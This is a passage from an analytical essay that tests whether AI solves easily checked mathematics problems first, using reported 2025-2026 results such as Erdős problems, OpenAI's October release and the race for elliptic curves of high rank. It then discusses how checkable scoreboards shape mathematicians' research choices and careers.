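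Even strong carry-over wouldn't remove the advantage of an automatic check, because without one somebody still has to read the proofs. In the third batch, GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost less than $4 each to produce, but thirty reviewers spent two days grading at most 50 of them, or at least 1.2 reviewer-days per solution. That is practical when a system is right seven times out of ten. If it were right once in a thousand attempts, finding one correct proof would take about 1,200 reviewer-days.

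More than half of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release came without a complete Lean proof, so the model was not limited to problems with a finished automatic check. But Leech and colleagues report that, within four days, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs.

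## Are the easily checked problems solved first?

Jason Wei published the verifier's law in July 2025. That month, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls the tipping point. The results since then make it possible to test the law, but it combines three claims that need separate tests:

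- AI will eventually solve every problem that has a solution and is easy to check.
- AI will solve problems sooner if they are easier to check.
- AI will stay far behind on problems that are hard to check.

### Why "eventually" says very little

The claim about what AI will eventually solve covers only problems that are "possible to solve", so if a checkable problem stays open, a defender of the law can say that it has no solution or that AI needs more time. The claim would hold even without AI, because a simple program could list every possible text in order of length and run the checker on each one. If a witness or a Lean proof exists, the program will reach it, although this could take far longer than the age of the universe.

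Wei's prediction about problems with all five properties is more useful because it has a deadline, the next few years. But it also covers only solvable problems, and if nobody beats a packing record, mathematicians may not know whether a better packing exists.

### Why checkable problems might fall sooner

The claim about order is more interesting because it could easily be false. It rests on four premises:

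1. If people can measure something, they can optimize it.
2. A cheap check lets a model make more attempts.
3. Developers spend more on problems with cheap checks.
4. Neither differences in difficulty nor skill carried over from other problems reverses the resulting order.

Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without a fast, objective check would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, and AI might have done just as well on those. A benchmark also mixes easy and hard questions, so its score can rise gradually, while a single open problem may give no sign of progress. The Andrews–Curtis experiments had a perfect check and still left 550 presentations unsolved. Developers can often make progress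 measurable by adding practice problems or a graded score, but this requires more than a way to recognize success.

Being able to try ten thousand times helps little if a model often succeeds on its first try. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the results in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI says each result took, on average, computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Even if few attempts are needed, an easy check would help people find the successes. Reviewing First Proof's third batch took 1.2 reviewer-days per solution. At that rate, judging a written proof for each of the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted would take one person about 20 years of working time.

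Developers don't spend money only on problems with easily checked solutions. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for one Millennium Prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The problem's fame probably explains this spending better than ease of checking does. The idea that developers favor easily checked problems is more convincing for training, where they need rewards that they can compute millions of times. If spending explains the order in which problems get solved, that order could change as soon as developers' priorities do.

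The premise about difficulty seems the weakest. In the earlier cost example, an automatic check made up for a hundredfold lower chance of success only because attempts were cheap. If an attempt costs $300 to generate and $1,200 for an expert to check, a problem that needs an expert is cheaper to solve than one with an automatic check if the model is more than five times as likely to solve it. Success rates can differ by much more than a factor of five. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős on every attempt and never solved 56 others.

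Training on checkable problems may also help a model solve other problems, which further weakens the premise. A defender of the law can reasonably reply that it describes a tendency among problems of similar difficulty, but then a list of solved problems can't confirm or refute it unless someone measures difficulty separately.

### What AI solved, in date order

The last column of this table shows whether the solution is a finite object that a program can check without a further proof.

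| Date | Result | Finite object? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve's first record constructions | Yes |
| January 2026 | Erdős problem 728, on divisibility | No |
| May 2026 | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | No |
| July 2026 | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture for three or more variables | Yes |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's ten results in mathematics and computer science | No |
| August 2026 | Hadamard matrix with 668 rows | Yes |
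| By October 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | No |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's 372 results | A minority |
| October 2026 | Faster matrix multiplication | Not clear |
| November 2026 | Proof that no faster exponent is possible | No |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | No |
| December 2026 | Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | No |

Constructions came first, which fits the law. AlphaEvolve set its records almost eight months before AI solved problem 728, one of the first Erdős problems solved by AI for which no one has found an earlier solution. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the proof from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Barreto then used Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, to certify its logic.

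From May 2026 it is much less clear that the easily checked problems are solved first. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the mathematician Noga Alon as calling this "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with what reports describe as a counterexample. Because no single arrangement of points can refute a claim about growth, the model had to construct arrangements for larger and larger *n* and prove that they contain too many unit distances. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance in a companion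 paper.

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is much easier to check than the long written proof that refuted the unit distance conjecture. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. To check a counterexample, a program only has to expand the determinant to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, then confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. The conjecture dates from 1939, and any computer algebra system could have checked a proposed counterexample for decades. Yet Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found one two months after the unit distance conjecture was refuted. Two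 problems attacked by two companies can't establish a general pattern, but they show that an easily checked answer can still be hard to find.

On August 1, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists mainly general theorems, such as new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and on how small certain circuits can be. One result constructs a group that isn't "sofic" (roughly, permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it), but the model also had to prove that the group isn't sofic. None of the ten seems to come down to a finite object that a program could check alone. The model wrote the Lean proofs only after it had found the arguments, so checking the finished proofs in Lean can't have guided the search.

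Commenting on the August results, Understanding AI noted that AI had solved only 3 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of open problems with checkable solutions, and that these were mostly less interesting ones. Epoch AI expects some of the 50 to have no solution, but probably fewer than 20. Most of the other 47 can presumably be solved, yet they were still open while a model was proving general theorems in several fields.

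Matrix multiplication lets us compare upper and lower bounds on the same quantity. Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about $n^\omega$ operations, and researchers want to know how small the exponent $\omega$ can be. A faster method gives an upper bound on $\omega$, and a program can check some of these methods directly. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, which gives $\omega \le \log_2 7 \approx 2.807$. A lower bound has to rule out every possible faster method, so an example can't prove one.

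*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) records that people had lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent $\omega$ to 2.3755 by 1990. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI published a faster method in October 2026 and a matching lower bound in November, which shows that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. The upper bound came first, as the law would suggest, but this is weak evidence for the law because the gap was only about a month and researchers would find it easier to look for a matching lower bound once they knew what it had to match.

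A disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been easier to check than a proof. Under the hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2, so a single exception would refute it, and a computer could confirm that exception by calculation. A proof has to cover infinitely many zeros. In October, OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that none of them has a real part above 7/8. On November 20, Alpöge released the full proof, found with Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in all of mathematics.

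### What the October release can show

OpenAI's release of October 6 is the largest body of evidence on this question. It contains 722 papers, grouped into 372 results. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), OpenAI said it had attempted about 4,000 problems, which gives a success rate of about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the 372 problems fully and special cases of another 27%. Full solutions therefore cover about 6% of the problems attempted.

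In its announcement, OpenAI describes Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results, or about 156, have a complete Lean proof. Only 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples.

The low share of counterexamples shows that AI isn't limited to problems of that type. It doesn't show whether AI is better at them, because that depends on how many of the attempted problems a counterexample could settle. Here are three possibilities:

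| Attempted problems that a counterexample could settle | Success rate on these | Success rate on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.5% | 8.2% |
| 21% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 40% | 4.9% | 12.3% |

The release supports the law if the true share is below 21% and counts against it if the share is higher. Many conjectures state that something holds in every case, so a counterexample could settle them if they are false. But nobody knows how many open conjectures are false.

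The 42% figure is a minimum for the share that Lean can check, but the release also includes results that are currently very hard to check. One answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof takes 62 pages and depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about them.

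### Two meanings of "checkable"

If "checkable" means that a witness can settle the problem, the law fits the results of 2025 fairly well but those of 2026 badly. AI first set records by finding constructions, but most of the major results since then have needed a general proof.

If "easily checked" means that Lean can check a proof, nearly every precise conjecture in mathematics qualifies, at least once Mathlib has the right definitions. The unit distance disproof, the August results and the Riemann hypothesis all have Lean proofs, so they fit the law, but they would also fit it if AI had solved them in the opposite order. In this sense of "easily checked", the law may help explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in subjects without exact proofs, but it can't predict which mathematical problems will be solved first.

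A narrower, testable version of the claim is that problems should be solved sooner if they can be stated with Mathlib's existing definitions and if formalizing a proof takes little work. The October result on the Riemann zeta function fits this well, because its Lean statement takes only nine lines. The unit distance problem fits badly, because its Lean proof ran to 1.2 million lines and came after people had checked the written argument. The prediction also becomes harder to test as models get better at formalizing their own proofs, since a Lean proof may exist because AI solved the problem, even if Lean didn't help solve it.

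### When a precise score isn't enough

The evidence from outside pure mathematics is also mixed. People can often confirm a software vulnerability by running an attack that exploits it, and reports of vulnerabilities have risen sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by August 5. *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports good evidence linking 18 of the 39 to AI.

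The same data show no clear acceleration by August 2026 in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, all of which have exact numerical scores. The Hutter Prize rewards programs that compress a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia text, and its record hadn't changed since October 2023. The chess program Stockfish improved by about 50 rating points a year, with no sign of speeding up. AI contributed to two competitions to train small neural networks quickly, but its contributions weren't unusually large.

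This is some evidence against the law, because these tasks come closer to having all five of Wei's properties than most open conjectures do. The discovery data have several possible explanations. People may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, language models may be worse at some types of optimization, or companies may be keeping their improvements secret. Some of the records may also be close to the best possible. One of the seven measures was the exponent of matrix multiplication, which OpenAI's October result then lowered by about 0.12, compared with 0.004 over the previous 36 years. The lack of progress by August was therefore poor evidence that AI couldn't make any.

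### Do hard-to-check problems lag far behind?

Wei expects AI to be much smarter at verifiable tasks, which would give it a "jagged edge" of ability. In mathematics, the gap between problems that can be checked automatically and well-specified research problems that can't now looks small. OpenAI tried the first batch of First Proof problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By October, each of the ten problems in the third batch had been solved by at least one AI system, although none of the problems had an automatic check.

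The gap may be larger for work that is harder to specify. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying in August that Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics or "posing interesting new conjectures". This fits Wei's expectation, but mathematicians have no agreed test for a good theory or an interesting question, so it would be hard to say when AI had caught up.

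The dates of solved problems are also biased in favour of the law. Anyone can confirm a matrix or a polynomial map on the day it is announced, but months may pass before experts have read a written proof. Problems whose solutions take longer to confirm will therefore look as if AI solved them later.

### Why Erdős problems fell early

Erdős problems were among the first open questions that AI solved in large numbers. Many of them have Lean statements, which let a system test its own proofs, so the verifier's law is one possible explanation. Several others explain different parts of what happened.

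Quanta Magazine attributes AI's success on Erdős problems mainly to their field. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than other areas. They also vary widely in difficulty, so some were easy enough for early models to solve. But field can't be the whole explanation, because as of August 2026 nobody had credited AI with solving any of the 78 questions in the Open Problems Project, a list in the neighbouring subject of computational geometry. By the same month, OpenAI's results covered areas as different as operator algebras and quantum complexity, so any advantage of Erdős's favourite fields had probably shrunk.

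Some of the early successes were answers already in the literature. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems marked as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that solved problem 1089 without its writers realizing it. Barreto and Price thought they had solved problem 333 on Christmas morning in 2025, until another user found that Erdős had published the answer in 1977.

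A model can also combine known methods in a way nobody has tried. OpenAI's October paper on the Riemann zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Knowledge of the literature helps here too, but combining methods is very different from finding a forgotten answer.

Another plausible reason is that people had neglected these problems. Epoch AI asked how hard people had previously tried to solve the problems in the early results. Bloom, who launched his Erdős problems website in 2023, hoped that modern techniques would clear up many of the more obscure ones. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, the site changed 111 problems from open to solved, or five to six a month, although some of the solutions were older. *How much has discovery accelerated?* also finds more solutions from 2024 on and has no good explanation for the rise. The new website is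 an obvious candidate, because it showed mathematicians which questions were open, and for some problems that attention may have mattered more than AI.

Neglect explains much less about the later results. The unit distance problem was famous, and Leech and colleagues report that the October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models. Even if OpenAI's model attempted all 500, it apparently solved 18% of them, compared with at most about 8% of the other problems it attempted. The ranking may be unreliable, and OpenAI may have spent more on famous problems. Still, if neglect were the main reason for AI's success, the success rate should have been lower on the famous problems.

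Which problems get solved probably depends a great deal on which ones are attempted. Bloom had collected scattered Erdős problems in one place and clarified ambiguous ones, and AI companies realized they could use the collection as a benchmark. The AlphaProof Nexus team attempted only the 353 Erdős problem statements that people had already formalized in Lean, so its system had no chance to solve the others. Checkability therefore affected the results by limiting which problems were attempted, whether or not it made them easier to solve.

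Selective reporting adds to this. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't reveal in its August announcement how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Brown acknowledged that Astra had failed on other major problems. Understanding AI guessed that the ten results represented at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI had tried, which would mean it had tried at least 200. If OpenAI had mostly tried problems of one type, its successes would mostly be of that type too.

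The early Erdős results seem to have come from a good list of problems, accessible fields and questions that few people had worked on. None of these explains the unit distance disproof or the Riemann hypothesis very well. Better general models seem to be the simplest explanation for those.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A better test would start with open problems that were not chosen for being easy to check. Researchers would search the literature and remove any problem already solved. Mathematicians would then record each problem's field, the number of papers about it, whether a witness could settle it, and whether it could be stated in Mathlib. They would also rate its importance, as Epoch AI's editorial board does for FrontierMath: Open Problems.

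The researchers would match pairs of problems that were similar except in how easy they were to check. One model would get the same budget for every problem, and the researchers would publish its failures as well as its successes. Referees would judge any claimed solution that a program couldn't check. The model would have access to a checker in only a random half of the attempts.

| If this explains the order | The comparison should show |
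|---|---|
| Checks help during the search | More successes when the model can use a checker |
| Training favours checkable problems | More successes on checkable problems, even without a checker |
| Field | No difference between matched problems in the same field |
| Existing literature | More successes on problems close to published results |
| Human neglect | Fewer successes on problems with more papers about them |
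| Choice of problems | No advantage for checkable problems once every problem gets an attempt |

Several explanations could be right at once, so the test would need enough problems to measure each effect. If the model solved 12% of the checkable problems and 6% of the others, researchers would need about 350 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $300 per attempt, 700 attempts would cost $210,000, slightly less than Adamczewski and Bloom's experiments with GPT-6 Astra cost. Estimating the effect of the checker separately would take more attempts, and the referees' time would add to the cost.

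OpenAI could make a cheaper version possible by publishing all of the roughly 4,000 problems its model attempted, including the failures. Mathematicians could then label the problems and compare success rates without running a model. The result would be less reliable, because OpenAI chose the problems and the labellers might know which ones the model had solved. But it would show what share of the attempted problems a counterexample could settle, which the October release does not report.

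## How checkable goals affect the choice of research questions

AI can only solve the problems that somebody gives it, and an automatic check can influence that choice before any work begins. It could do so in four ways:

- AI developers choose targets that they can score.
- Researchers restate their questions in a form that a program can check.
- People leave areas where AI is strong.
- Money and prestige go to those who lead a scoreboard.

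Each of these has happened at least once, mostly in 2026. It is much less certain that they are changing what mathematicians as a whole work on, because most of the evidence comes from individual cases and much of the argument is about the future.

### Developers choose targets they can score

The clearest documented case is Bloom's list of Erdős problems, which AI companies adopted as a benchmark. This changed how people price the problems. Quanta Magazine points out that Erdős offered prizes for some of them, from $10 to thousands of dollars, while people now quote the cost of the tokens needed for a solution.

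Businesses also seem to favor work that can be checked. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that AI adoption has clustered in work that people can check quickly, such as summaries, images and code. This is weak evidence about how AI companies choose conjectures, because it concerns where firms use AI.

Developers probably won't neglect every problem they can't score. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, which no finite object could settle. A problem's fame or a recent human success on it can attract developers as much as an easy check can. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) covers a controversy over OpenAI and a record that a person had just set on a question related to the twin prime conjecture.

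### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether the *rank* of an elliptic curve can be arbitrarily large. Examples can't prove that the rank has an upper limit, but a program can easily check whether a new curve has a higher rank than the previous record, and the search for such curves became a race between August and October 2026.

The equation $y^2 = x^3 - 2$ defines an elliptic curve. A rational point is a solution in which *x* and *y* are both fractions or whole numbers, such as (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. One can build new rational points from old ones. The tangent to the curve at (3, 5) meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), and flipping the sign of *y* gives another solution. A line through two known points leads to a new one in the same way. On this curve, repeating these steps from (3, 5) eventually produces every rational point,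 so the rank is 1. A curve of rank 31 needs 31 starting points, none of which can come from the others. (Some curves also have a few extra points that don't count towards the rank.)

To prove that a curve has rank at least 31, one lists 31 rational points and shows that they are independent. A program checks that each point satisfies the equation, then computes a number called a height pairing for every pair of points. The points are independent if the 31-by-31 table of these numbers has a nonzero determinant. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* page lists 31 such points and gives the determinant as about 5.5 × 10³⁹.

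The list proves only a lower bound, because the curve may have more independent points that nobody has found. The upper bounds depend on unproved conjectures. MathWorld's *Elliptic Curve Rank* explains the argument for a curve with 30 known points. Every elliptic curve has an L-function, which encodes how many solutions the curve's equation has modulo each prime. Under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, this function's zero at *s* = 1 has multiplicity at most 31. A symmetry of the function forces the multiplicity to be even, so it is at most 30. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture equates the multiplicity with the rank, so the rank is exactly 30 if both conjectures hold. (The original Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, is about a different function.) The highest rank that anyone has determined exactly without such assumptions is 20.

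The record had risen by one in 18 years. It then rose by three in about eight weeks:

| Announced | Rank at least | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | 28 | Noam Elkies |
| August 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| August 20, 2026 | 30 | Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, with Claude |
| August 23, 2026 | 31 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude |
| By October 17, 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

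The last date comes from a Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026). The University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the curve's 32 points.

Before the race, Epoch AI had turned the question into a benchmark problem, *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*. A model must give a curve's coefficients and the *x*-coordinates of 30 independent points, which a program then checks. Epoch rated the problem only "moderately interesting", but hoped that an AI solution would come from a useful new idea.

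It is unclear whether it did. *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (Elkies, 2026) describes the method behind the 2006 record. Elkies built a family of curves, one for each fraction *t*, with formulas in *t* that give 17 independent points. Elkies then searched for values of *t* that give extra points, and found 28 independent points at *t* = −9529/5471. Until the summer of 2026, every known curve of rank above 24 came from the same surface, as far as Elkies knew. Elkies checked that the curves of rank 30 and 31 do not belong to this family.

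As of late August, Alpöge and Howell had not revealed how they found their curves. Bischoff reports in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they used a relatively simple prompt and a Claude model that isn't public, and that both already knew the field well. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), the searches that raised the record to 32 used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. If so, the AI-assisted searches probably applied an old approach to new families of curves. A benchmark that accepts any 30 valid points doesn't test whether they came from a new idea.

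### What the race changed

The leaderboard seems to have attracted a lot of work. The first curve of rank 30 is entry 273, and the curve of rank 32 is entry 4,239. If the board numbers entries in order of arrival, people submitted almost 4,000 curves in about eight weeks. Some of these curves may be older or come from automated searches, and the news about AI may have attracted people as much as the board did. But the entry numbers are better evidence of a shift in effort than one person's testimony.

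The record rank seldom rises, and only by whole numbers, so the board also ranks curves by three measures of size, including the conductor. Someone can therefore set a record by finding a smaller curve of the same rank. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (Costa and Lozano-Robledo, 2026) reports that by October, Ritik Jain and Samuel Li had found several curves of rank at least 31 with smaller conductors than Alpöge and Howell's.

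Some older work also became public during the race. Elkies and Klagsbrun had found a curve of rank at least 30 in September 2025, almost a year before the AI result, but announced it only in August 2026. Elkies had also never published the equation for the 2006 family, whose coefficients run to about 800 digits. He expected others to reconstruct it as a difficult exercise, but nobody did until August 2026, when Michael Rubinstein succeeded with help from Claude and Grok. Elkies published the formulas and proofs later that month. Rubinstein's message arrived the day before the first AI-found curve appeared, so not everything that happened that month was a result of the race, although AI helped in both cases.

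The main question is still open. Elkies and Klagsbrun, in *New rank records for elliptic curves having rational torsion*, describe models in which only finitely many curves have rank above 21. A single curve of rank 32 could be one of these exceptions, so only an infinite collection of curves with rank 22 or more would contradict the models. The highest rank known to occur for infinitely many curves is 19. Elkies announced that record nearly two decades ago and, in August 2026, believed it still stood.

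A scoreboard for infinite families would therefore be more relevant to the original question. Building one should be possible, because researchers can also use a determinant to show that points given by formulas in *t* are independent. The existing board ranks single curves, so its users have more reason to look for an exceptional curve than for a better family. Searching for one can still lead to the other. Elkies's family, for example, produced both kinds of record.

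More general research has also used the record curves. Costa and Lozano-Robledo studied how rank grows when coordinates may include certain square roots as well as fractions. Starting from the curve of rank at least 32, they can choose *n* square roots that raise the rank to at least 32 + *n*. Their method works for other curves too, and they had the paper's main ideas before they started using language models. TheQuestion they studied therefore doesn't seem to have come from the race for record ranks, though the race supplied a striking example for their theorem.

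Mathematicians chose rank as a score and competed over it before AI made the competition faster. CTNT 2020, a number theory summer school at the University of Connecticut, offered a prize to the student team that found the curve with the highest rank.

### Questions chosen because they suit AI

In May 2026, the American Institute of Mathematics gathered mathematicians at the California Institute of Technology and asked them for questions that could use AI's ability to sift through vast numbers of possibilities. Rachel Pries proposed the inverse Galois problem, participants bid on the problems they wanted to attack, and six people who had never worked together formed a team. They found a polynomial for the group M23 in less than three months (Chiou, *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem*).

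A polynomial's *Galois group* describes which rearrangements of its solutions leave every equation with rational coefficients true. For $x^2 + 1 = 0$, the solutions are *i* and −*i*, and one can swap them or leave them alone, so the group has two elements. Known algorithms can find the group of any given polynomial. The inverse problem is to find a polynomial that has a given group. The 26 sporadic groups don't belong to any regular family, and in the 1980s mathematicians found polynomials for all of them except M23.

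The organizers asked for problems that suited AI, and this affected which of the many open problems six people spent their summer on. The mathematicians didn't have to replace a deep question with an easier one, because the M23 problem was already well known and a polynomial had always been a checkable answer to it. This is the best documented case of mathematicians choosing a research question because it suited AI.

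Amateurs and professionals also raced to find polynomials for all 25,000 cases of another version of the problem, and completed the list. The cases are probably the possible Galois groups of irreducible polynomials of degree 24, of which there are exactly 25,000. Strangers could share the work without trusting one another, because a program could check each polynomial. Unlike the race for higher ranks, this one had a definite end, but the completed list does not settle whether every finite group is the Galois group of some polynomial.

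In other cases, people have to restate a question before a program can check an answer, as when they write Lean statements of old conjectures. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) argues that AI tools work better the more completely people specify the space to search. This gives researchers a reason to prefer tightly specified questions, and critics predict that these will displace vaguer but more important ones. The race over rank shows how this could happen, but it doesn't show that anyone stopped studying whether ranks are bounded.

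### Who leaves, and who joins

Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, no longer works on them. He told Quanta Magazine that "there is no point anymore" since AI started solving them. This is direct evidence that a mathematician left an area because AI was strong there. Terence Tao has also stepped away from the Erdős problem community, but his case is weaker evidence because the reason given is that he wanted to get work done.

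Wouter van Doorn, by contrast, now does more mathematics than before, often with collaborators who contact him through Bloom's website, where he is one of the most active commenters. He almost completed a master's degree in mathematics and now works in customer service. In 2024 he took six months off work to do mathematics, partly because he expected AI to overtake him and wanted to finish some projects himself first. He says many of his recent papers should mostly be credited to AI, and he spends his time understanding, simplifying and generalizing its ideas.

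These two cases are compatible because AI makes a problem less attractive to someone who values being the one to solve it, but more accessible to someone who couldn't have solved it alone. The number of people working on Erdős problems could therefore rise even as experts leave.

AI can also broaden what one person works on. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, told Understanding AI that learning a technique from another field used to mean reading a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help. AI can now direct him to the results he needs.

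Some mathematicians have changed fields. On the day he received a Fields Medal in July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Alon says that several first-rate mathematicians have left for AI companies, partly for the pay and partly because the most exciting work may now be happening there.

The largest dataset on early-career mathematicians covers their careers rather than their research topics. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, so the results hardly reflect its effects. Worried people may also have been more likely to respond. The figure doesn't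 measure whether people are abandoning areas where AI is strong, because a student could expect to leave academia but keep the same thesis topic until then, or could change topic in order to stay.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed about 41 million papers from fields such as biology, chemistry and physics. Scientists who used AI published more papers and received more citations, but the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5% narrower, probably because AI draws researchers to questions with plenty of data. This applies only loosely to mathematics, because many of the papers used older forms of machine learning to analyse data, and a proof doesn't need a large dataset. Easy checks might have a similar effect in mathematics, but testing this would require comparing the topics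 of mathematics papers before and after AI tools became useful.

### Prestige and money

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a former research mathematician, argues that mathematicians were giving too much credit for theorems long before AI could prove them. He describes an unwritten code in which definitions earn no credit, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to those who prove the hardest theorems.

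Bessis takes his evidence from his own career. He once generalized the axioms of an area called Garside theory. Finding the right definitions was hard, but the theorem he wanted then followed in a few pages. He never submitted the paper to a journal, although other people used its definitions in a 700-page book. A different paper raised his status by using one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, though he considers the definitions the better work.

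He also mentions a theorem he announced on the last slide of a talk and never wrote up. He had hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but later realized that claiming the result had removed anyone else's incentive to do so. An AI company could have the same effect by announcing an answer without explaining it. If credit goes only to whoever finds the answer first, people have little reason to write the explanation later.

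Bessis's account is one person's view of a profession, and the conjecture he settled shows that proving theorems and developing concepts often support each other. But his account does point to a problem with the hope that AI will free people to work on concepts. If mathematicians keep hiring people for proving theorems, young researchers can't switch to concepts without hurting their chances of getting a job, even if AI proves theorems better than they do.

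There is less evidence about funding. AI companies have offered sponsorship for solving open problems, as in the Caltech competition described below. Understanding AI reports that the White House has recommended moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions, in a report that uses AI in mathematics as a case study. Cuts to mathematics funding based on a public belief that AI can replace mathematicians are still only a prediction.

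### Would the shift be a loss?

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration, signed by 25 Fields Medal winners in September 2026, against the way AI companies use mathematical problems as benchmarks. The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good landmark because solving it almost always required new insight. Other mathematicians would then study and simplify the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. If AI produces answers much faster than people can do this, the number of solved problems may rise without an increase in understanding.

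The medallists also worry about students. Supervisors often choose a problem because working on it will develop a student's skills. If AI solves it first, the student may lose both the publication and the training. The medallists also object to rushed announcements that lack a proper account of the method or credit for earlier work.

Part of this concern has a historical precedent. Early in his career, William Thurston proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. In a 1994 essay, he described how other mathematicians then left the field, which soon collapsed. He blamed himself for giving people answers without the understanding they wanted. Solving a field's problems can therefore drive researchers away even when no AI is involved. But on Thurston's account, better explanations might have prevented this, which suggests that solving problems quickly is less harmful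 than solving them without explaining how.

The work that followed the unit distance disproof supports the more optimistic view. Within weeks, mathematicians wrote a streamlined version of the proof and substantially improved the result. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, which holds that any set of numbers must have either very many sums of pairs or very many products of pairs. They found sets of real numbers for which both grow more slowly than expected, though the question for whole numbers remains open. The AI result therefore created new work for people, including work on a question that no one had asked the AI.

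But few proofs get as much attention as that one. Nine commentators for each of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release would mean about 3,300 commentaries. Most of the results are less important and need less attention, but people can't study hundreds of proofs as closely as they studied that one.

Daniel Litt imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain any of them. He argues that mathematicians would be thrilled and would still have plenty to do, because they would start asking questions and keep working until they understood the answers. This is convincing if understanding is the goal, but it assumes that the guides are excellent. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one can check the counterexample but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Neckrasov's experience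 suggests that AI can already act as a guide to some of the existing literature. Litt's argument depends more on whether AI can explain its own discoveries equally well than on how many it makes.

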